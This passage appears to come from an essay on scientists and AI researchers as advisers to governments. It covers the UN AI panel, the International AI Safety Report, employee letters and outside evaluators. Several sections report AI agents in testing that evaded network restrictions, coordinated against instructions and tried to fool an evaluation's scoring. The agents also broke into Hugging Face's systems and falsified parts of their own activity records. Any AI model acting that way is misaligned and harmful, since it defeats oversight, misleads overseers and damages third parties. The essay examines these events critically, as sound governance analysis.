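The scientists' influence on this result is hard to trace. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) says that independent expertise was essential to clarifying the risks. Campaigners and researchers had promoted the idea of human control since 2013, and the agreed text includes it, but without the word "meaningful". Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise this control indirectly.

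Scientists may have more to do in the next two years. In September the United States suggested subgroups devoted to legal or technical questions. France listed subjects that still needed expert discussion, including how to test these weapons and how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission. Technical subgroups could be a way of delaying a decision, and campaigners will probably suspect that. They could also do some of the work that the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban, if governments send engineers.

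### American and Chinese experts

The United States and China have the most advanced military AI, and their experts also meet outside the UN. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Many participants are former officials and officers, who speak only for themselves, as scientists did at the Pugwash conferences. They have compared definitions of technical terms and discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons.

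In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts on both sides had favoured such a commitment, but it was easy to make because neither government had said it wanted to hand the decision to a machine. Neither government offered the other a way to check that it was keeping the commitment.

In a lecture at Tsinghua in the summer of 2026, Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, made the more ambitious suggestion of a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define (Yang, 2026). *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* reports that he thought a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now and wanted the United States and China to take up the issue. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should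 lead in making rules and not wait for Europe.

Scientists could define a threshold that both governments could test for, such as a maximum rate of wrongly flagged civilians or a minimum time for a human to stop an attack. To call that threshold critical, they would have to know what each government feared most. The governments would also have to agree on what the moratorium prohibited. In 2021 China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Under such a ban, inspectors would find no violations in laboratories, and the evidence would have to come from a battlefield.

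## Scientific panels on advanced AI

Two international groups of scientists now advise governments on advanced AI. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments set both up to supply evidence without recommending policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. He has also called for international controls on AI like those on nuclear weapons.

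### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. More than 30 people wrote this edition. The British government's AI Security Institute ran the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded.

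More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed a draft. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility.

Any member of the Group of Scientific Experts on nuclear testing could hold up a report by disagreeing, but the International AI Safety Report did not require anyone's consent. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical of such warnings. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government. This keeps one dissenter from blocking a finding, but the disclaimer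 does not show who disagreed or about what.

The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes officials as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report leaves officials to decide which mistake would be worse, much as Jeffrey thought scientists should.

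The finding by Bengio and his colleagues about biological weapons shows how they state uncertainty. They report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before releasing them, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would help, and Bengio and his colleagues do not present the safeguards as proof of the danger.

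Their forecast for 2030 is harder for officials to use when deciding how quickly to prepare, because it excludes almost nothing. They write that progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and their executive summary gives no probabilities. Leaving them out fits the frankness Betz asks of scientists, since it may be that nobody can estimate them.

The choice of topics also influences what governments hear. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, the writers consulted widely and then narrowed the report to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly because uncertainty about them is greatest. They expected the UN panel to cover the broader concerns.

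### The UN panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms as individuals. They review existing research but do not conduct their own. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, and they can add shorter thematic briefs when they think them necessary.

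Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that more than 2,600 people had applied. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish them.

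Governments disagreed about how much control to keep over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, and that richer countries fiercely opposed any such role. The richer countries largely prevailed. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the UN does not review or approve the AI panel's findings. The IPCC also takes six or seven years to complete an assessment, which would be far too slow for AI.

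The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so the resolution does not explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. Oweke also notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. This restriction probably made the panel easier to agree on, but the same system can have both civilian and military uses. For example, an army could also use an agent that can break into a company's computers. Guterres seems to have found the limit awkward. According to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises official meetings, he told reporters that weaponisation was a major concern and that the panel should clarify what technologies existed and how people were using them.

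At the panel's first meeting, Guterres said that its work was scientific, whereas that of an earlier UN advisory body on AI had been policy-oriented (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). He kept to this distinction in July, when the panel published its first findings (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report*, 2026). The panel assessed the evidence, and Guterres added the political message himself, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

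The panel's wording was less neutral than this division suggests. Its main warning, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), is that nobody can guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is surely true, but the same is true of many technologies, and it doesn't indicate how likely the harm is. By leading with this warning, the panel put the burden of proof on people who think AI is safe. That is a choice about inductive risk, and officials might have made it differently.

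Critics also considered the panel's definitions political. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) argues that the panel defined AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He thinks this apparent neutrality makes those people harder to hold responsible. Elsewhere in the report, however, the panel wrote that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. Another critique, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* in Tech Policy Press, describes a UN-backed Global AI Fund as the panel's "proposed response" to the concentration of computing power. If the panel proposed the fund rather than merely listing it as an option, it went beyond its mandate.

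### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel's first thematic brief dealt with an incident at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) on cybersecurity problems. The agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got around the limits on their network access, communicated with one another when they were supposed to work separately, and cheated on an evaluation. They also broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

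The panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. Its members relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the AI testing organisation METR, and other research, and had no access of their own to OpenAI's systems. Much as in 1945, the organisation that built the technology held most of the evidence. The panel had warned in July that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel nonetheless relied heavily on developers' evidence. METR's investigation reduced but did not remove this problem for the brief.

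The table sorts some of the panel's statements by type. They come from the panel's web summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*; its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026); and extracts in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

| Statement | Type | Support |
|---|---|---|
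| Agents bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of two companies' systems | Observation | The companies' disclosures and METR's investigation |
| The agents collectively pursued a goal that their developers had not assigned | Inference | Fits what the agents did and wrote, but critics explain it differently |
| Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own | Inference | Needs research beyond this incident |
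| A local failure could spread across companies and borders | Forecast | This one reached a second company; the panel gives no probability of worse |
| People overlooked basic cybersecurity practices | Evaluation | Specialists can compare OpenAI's precautions with accepted practice |
| The traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling" | Evaluation, with a forecast inside it | Depends on how well ordinary safeguards work elsewhere |

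The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, which it defined as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. But it declined to treat its uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control.

The inference about goals is the most important step in the brief. An AI system that fails because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as its developers make it more capable. The panel argued that greater capability does not fix misalignment, in which a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Greater skill helps such a system pursue the wrong goal. If the incident was a case of misalignment, as the panel thought, similar incidents should become more serious as agents become more capable.

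Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this account. In their view, the agents worked as OpenAI had built them to. OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were, they argue, the logical result. They think the panel blamed the model for a company's failure, and that making companies legally liable would be a better remedy than more technical research.

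Their criticism of the panel's language is mostly fair. The panel wrote that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. But it also wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. METR could read the agents' messages, which may have helped to predict what the agents did next, but the messages cannot establish that a program was willing to do anything.

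The two accounts of what caused the incident are more compatible than Tucker and his co-authors suggest. Even on their account, a more capable agent in the same situation would probably find more shortcuts, which is what worries the panel. OpenAI can also be responsible for a system that behaved in ways the company did not intend. The panel and Tucker's group disagree mainly about remedies. The panel discussed liability, but stressed that courts would struggle to establish causation and reasonable care, and that some losses might be too large for one firm to cover. Scientists can explain how the agents got out, but legislators and courts have to decide how much of the cost OpenAI should bear.

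### Are safeguards "unravelling"?

The word "unravelling" comes from the press release and does not appear in the panel's web summary of the brief. The summary says, more cautiously, that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. Many journalists used the stronger wording, and Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* attributed it to the report itself.

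The sentence does not break the rule against prescribing policy, because a minister who believed it could still decide to halt the training of agents, pay for better computer security, or do nothing because no policy seemed likely to work. But the General Assembly also asked for evidence-based assessments, and there is little evidence for this one.

According to the same press release, the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. If so, the incident may show only that OpenAI applied the traditional safeguards badly. To show that the safeguards no longer work, the panel would need cases in which people applied them properly and agents still got past them.

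Some evidence supports this. The agents had reached the internet by exploiting a security vulnerability, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?*, so OpenAI had not simply left internet access open. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar breaches in tests of their own models. The British AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but its testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the safeguards. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against treating that number as a failure rate for ordinary products.

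Outside experts also drew different conclusions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that AI had not escaped human control in the way science fiction imagines, and that companies benefit from exaggerating what their systems can do. The security expert Bruce Schneier took the growing number of incidents more seriously. Given this disagreement, the panel could have written that several safeguards had failed together and that nobody yet knew how often they would fail against better agents. That wording would have attracted less attention but described the evidence more accurately.

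Another sentence in the press release comes closer to breaking the mandate because it makes a recommendation, although one that few people would oppose. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's own news service then presented the whole brief as a demand, in a story carried by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

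In its brief, the panel acted as what Pielke calls an honest broker, reviewing practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. The publicity followed the mandate less closely than the brief did.

### Alarming language and Bengio's two roles

On the day they released the brief, several panel members criticised alarming language about AI, according to Gulf News' *Panel warns apocalyptic AI rhetoric obscures real but uncertain technology risks*. They were answering a reporter's question about recent statements by former company employees, one of whom had said that AI developers themselves believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

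Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that scientists should work out what they do and do not know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, complained that people describe AI either as the end of the world or as nothing to worry about. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from their extrapolations, which specialists still dispute. He thought shouting was a poor tactic because people with the opposite opinion could shout just as hard.

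The three largely agreed with one another, but their advice was hard to reconcile with the press release of the same day, which described the panel's concern about training as "insidious and grave". It was also hard to reconcile with an interview Bengio had given six days earlier, which the news agency AFP headlined as a warning that humanity was losing control. The headline was stronger than his words. In the version published by RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he said there was a reason companies were saying "we're losing control". He mentioned the destruction of humanity as a possible outcome, but called it an extreme.

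In the interview, Bengio also compared AI with nuclear weapons as an international problem, and called for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards to govern it. This was plainly advocacy, but he does not seem to have used the UN panel's authority to support it. The AFP article introduced him as a professor and the founder of LawZero, a non-profit organisation, and did not mention the panel. The rule separating advice from decision allows advocacy of this kind.

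Audiences may find it hard to separate the roles of adviser and advocate. Within eight days, Bengio advocated treaties, presented the panel's findings and attended a Security Council meeting on AI. This gives a government that dislikes treaties an easy reason to distrust the findings, even if they are all correct. Garwin avoided this problem for a time by staying out of the public debate over Safeguard. If Bengio did the same, the panel might look more neutral, but the public would hear less from one of the people who understand AI best.

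LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop a new kind of AI that is safe by design, further complicates his position. The day after the interview, it received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. In the panel's press release, he said that the incident raised serious questions about how companies currently train agents. If governments accept that view, they have more reason to pay for an alternative. He may well be right, and the panel's *Panel Members* page discloses his position at LawZero. But readers cannot tell how much he shaped the brief's account of training, or what the members who disagreed with him said.

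### Conflicts of interest

Critics had questioned the panel's independence before the brief appeared. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at large American technology companies. In their July article, Tucker and colleagues listed the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. They found no amounts or conditions for the funding, and no published declarations of the members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote the article, had belonged to the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

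Four days after the brief came out, the British newspaper *Byline Times* published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), which alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The admission is important because Guterres had told the members in March that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial. It does not show that a donor changed any finding, and the brief was not flattering to OpenAI.

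The best defence of the panel's membership is that few people are experts on the most capable AI systems. Companies pay for much of the research and control access to their newest models, so a panel that excluded everyone with ties to them would know less about its subject. Guterres invited experts from the leading laboratories to engage with the panel's work after the brief. Nuclear weapons posed the same problem, and former directors of weapons laboratories sat on the American test-ban panel of 2002.

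This defence is only partly convincing. The UN had more than 2,600 applicants, about 65 for every seat, although probably few of them had worked on the most advanced models. Scarcity is a reason to appoint some people with conflicts, but it doesn't justify keeping the details private. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

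Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish each member's declaration of interests, adopt rules on when a member must step aside, and explain how it reaches conclusions when members disagree. The General Assembly asked the panel to assess the evidence, and the panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement. In July, however, it presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. Forty experts from different fields and regions must have disagreed about something that would matter to a government.

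### How governments have used the reports

Governments have paid attention to the reports, but a decision that depended on them is harder to find. In February 2026 Bengio discussed the *International AI Safety Report* with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo in Delhi. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records that he named autonomous agents with access to credentials and the internet as a key emerging risk. The safety report had also warned that models were increasingly able to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. The OpenAI agents began to do much the same about three months later, so governments and companies had been warned in time.

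On 21 September, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres welcomed the declaration and supported the panel's brief on the same day. He also noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain thresholds. The brief is unlikely to have caused the declaration, because diplomats must have drafted most of it before the brief was published.

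In October three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for "control incidents". They defined these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without an operator or an attacker directing them. The definition covers much of what happened at OpenAI and would help companies report similar events consistently. It is not clear that the panel influenced it, since the agencies could draw on the same company disclosures and on the British tests.

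The panel will present its next annual report to governments at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in 2027. Governments do not approve the panel's findings, but they can decide whether it continues. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the UN's wider agreement on digital technology.

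## AI company researchers as witnesses and campaigners

The UN panel could study the most advanced AI systems only through evidence that companies or their invited investigators released. The researchers who build those systems see much more, and in 2026 many of them said publicly that the world might need to slow the work down. Like the Chicago scientists who signed Szilard's petition, they were warning about a technology they had helped to make. But those scientists worked for the government that would decide how to use the bomb, while AI researchers work for companies, some of them run by the best-known campaigners.

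### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

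The signers made two technical claims: that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI's capabilities then growing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signers are good witnesses to the first claim because it concerns what their own employers believe. The employers could still be wrong, and the statement offered no data on either claim.

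They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. But Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, told CNN's readers that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the wording was skilful. People could sign without believing that a slowdown was already necessary, and the statement did not spell out the gravest dangers. This attracted more signers but made their signatures less informative. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found wide disagreement in the signers' personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should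 take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to slow down a "deadly race" to survive.

Officials put Szilard's petition in a secret file in 1945, but in 2026 two of the employers endorsed their employees' letter almost at once. Anthropic told Gold it was glad to see broad agreement. OpenAI accepted, in a statement Zvi quotes, that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold's article appeared. Endorsing the letter required little of the companies, since it did not commit any of them to do anything.

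The letter's case for government help depends on the claim that no company or country can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, so a promise to slow down won't hold unless somebody can punish those who break it. But companies might prefer to go slowly as long as their rivals did too, in which case they would need only good evidence of what the others were doing.

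John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another company, seems to have had the second situation in mind. He signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and he wanted companies to start designing arrangements for it before the government stepped in. If he is right, outside inspectors might be enough, but otherwise a government would have to impose penalties. Machine-learning research does not settle which description is correct, although executives presumably know what their own companies would do.

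### Company heads as witnesses

Company heads briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, and Geoffrey Hinton briefed Congress. Both had been warning about AI for several years.

Hinton's best-known argument is that capable AI systems would tend to seek power. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) summarises his reasoning. An AI system completes a large task by pursuing smaller goals, and gaining power is a useful smaller goal because it makes almost any task easier. Hinton fears that a very manipulative system could eventually take control without people noticing. A legislator can follow this argument without trusting Hinton's authority. However, it does not show how strong the tendency would be in a real system, and McNamara notes that other experts see little hard evidence of a threat to human existence.

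Amodei's views have changed more. He testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Amodei (2023) said that long-term risks were abstract and distant, which made them hard for policymakers to approach, and suggested working on more imminent risks as practice. He most wanted senators to consider medium-term risks, which he put two to three years away by extrapolating from the pace of progress.

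Three years later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

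Amodei can see how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, though outsiders cannot easily check his account. His forecast about the botnet is much less certain. It relies on an estimate of how quickly agents will improve, and it assumes they will stay as misaligned as they were in July. Someone who expects companies to correct the agents' behaviour in the meantime can accept the estimate and still reject the forecast.

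Amodei's policy demands rest on further premises, including some about how the Chinese government would behave, and running an AI company gives him no special knowledge of that. He wanted every leading company to admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He rejected a complete pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In Gilpin's scheme, this would put him close to the finite containment school, which wanted to keep the weapons and continue seeking an agreement.

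The rule that advisers should leave decisions to others hardly fits Amodei, because he already makes some of those decisions himself. Oppenheimer could only recommend that the United States not build the hydrogen bomb, but Amodei can slow down Anthropic. He argues that restraint by one company would achieve too little, which may be true. But when he testifies to a legislature, he is a technical witness who also heads one of the companies it would regulate.

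### Resigning in order to speak

Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to discuss the risks of AI more openly. Other researchers have since issued public warnings when they left AI companies, or have complained that they could not.

In June 2024 eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. According to the New York Post (2024), they wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against critics, to support an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, and to allow open criticism that revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group called the company reckless but offered few details. This was a little unfair to people who were objecting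 to agreements that kept them quiet, but readers still had no way to judge whether OpenAI was reckless. The demands were easier to assess because they concerned procedure, and a person could support them without believing that AI was especially dangerous.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week it began testing advertisements on ChatGPT. She had been a researcher there for two years, working partly on how the company built and priced its models, so she could speak from experience about its priorities. She wrote in *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit* (Hitzig, 2026) that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

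Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said after he left in September that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone this decade. A reporter later put this claim to members of the UN panel. Gulf News also mentions a former Google DeepMind engineer who said it might already be too late to prevent human extinction.

Coxon's statement is testimony about his colleagues' opinions. He had worked at two of the leading companies and heard people there speak privately, so he may well have reported those opinions accurately, but he could not vouch in the same way that they were correct. An anonymous survey of employees would be better evidence of what developers believe and would show how many disagree.

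### Contracts, shares and evidence

The Manhattan Project's scientists worked under military secrecy. At an AI company, confidentiality rests largely on a contract, which makes it easier to relax. The company can release an employee from the agreement, and a legislature can pass a law protecting people who report dangers. But a company also has reasons for secrecy unrelated to public safety, such as protecting its methods from competitors.

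AI researchers may also own shares in their employer. The scientists who built the atomic bomb at Los Alamos had careers and reputations at stake, but no equity. McNamara considers AI experts more closely tied to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. Anthropic had already taken the first formal step toward selling shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

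It is hard to say which way owning shares in their company would bias researchers. A warning could lower the shares' value by encouraging strict regulation, or raise it by making the company's product sound extraordinarily powerful. A researcher who gives up shares to speak is probably sincere, but that does not make their forecast more accurate.

The biggest practical difference from nuclear weapons is that AI companies hold the evidence. University scientists could study nuclear tests through fallout and seismic waves, but an AI system in training normally leaves no trace outside the company. The Hugging Face attack left traces because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, which The Decoder reports was at least a week after the first signs of trouble.

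### What METR could see at OpenAI

OpenAI then invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms in unusual detail. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

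The three investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could not read all this in the time available, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully falsified small parts of the record of their own activity.

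OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators therefore had a lot of evidence about how the agents behaved but very little about how well OpenAI had supervised them. Tucker's group, which blamed the company more than the model, would have needed evidence about that supervision.

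OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. The investigators would say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important, so it could not hide such a removal. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

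The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR also depends on good relations with companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They write in a footnote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Government advisers have long had the same worry about losing access, but few have said so in their reports.

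Outside access still improved public understanding of the attack. According to earlier accounts, the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. A company trying to prevent another attack needs to know this, because hiding the answers would not have removed their reason for attacking.

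### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay proposed giving evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and compared them with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open in later negotiations, and in October it announced an agreement with METR. It also engaged SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, on narrower terms.

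| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three, for six days | Six, with continuing access | Not stated |
| Material | Messages and transcripts from one incident | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report |
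| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require narrow redactions that METR may publicly dispute | Anthropic must approve |

METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better than those it had at OpenAI. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. That could give employees with concerns an alternative to resigning.

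The security consultant Jacob Krell objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The comparison with banks is also weak because bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic selected METR voluntarily.

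Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compares this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business. That rule seems sensible, since an accountant with the same conflict would struggle to persuade investors that an audit was independent.

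These evaluators are a new kind of adviser who see confidential material, as insider advisers do, but report to the public and have no official post. Their findings can also reach governments indirectly, as when the UN panel used METR's investigation in its brief. If OpenAI had excluded something important from that investigation, the panel would have had trouble finding it elsewhere.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

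Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping the rules it must obey to suit itself. The critics have some evidence. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 he called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, with a government agency able to block unsafe ones. A rich company can afford such tests more easily than a new competitor can. Amodei points out that laws Anthropic has supported exempt firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions free them from the burden.

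Other policies he favours would also hold back Anthropic's rivals. He wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and to stop competitors from copying a model by training on its outputs, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also argues for coordinated pacing partly on the grounds that it would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His warnings may still be sincere, because a policy can benefit both the public and Anthropic.

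Ojha replies in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei said the same things when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This counts against the idea that he invented the danger to protect a lead. However, a company that is behind also gains if the leader has to slow down. The employees' letter is somewhat better evidence, because people at competing companies signed it, and a rule that helped Anthropic against Google would not appeal to Google's staff. But the established companies still share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

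Zvi criticises Anthropic from the opposite direction. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the company encourages others to race by racing itself, while its safety standards remain "woefully inadequate". In his view, Amodei understates the danger because he has to believe that careful management can make it small.

People usually defend employees' warnings by saying that employees see the risks first, which is often true. One of the models involved in the July attack was an unreleased internal system that no university could have tested. But OpenAI was slow to recognise what its own agents had done, which shows that employees are in the best position to notice a danger only if someone is looking for it.

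Some of the best testimony in the July letter is evidence that outsiders can examine. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta and a specialist in computer security, cited two sets of test problems, CyberGym and ExploitGym, and wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit real weaknesses in software. Other researchers can run and criticise such tests. Wijk and colleagues found, for example, that some ExploitGym tasks are impossible to complete as intended, which is a reason to read its scores carefully.

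### Meetings outside the companies

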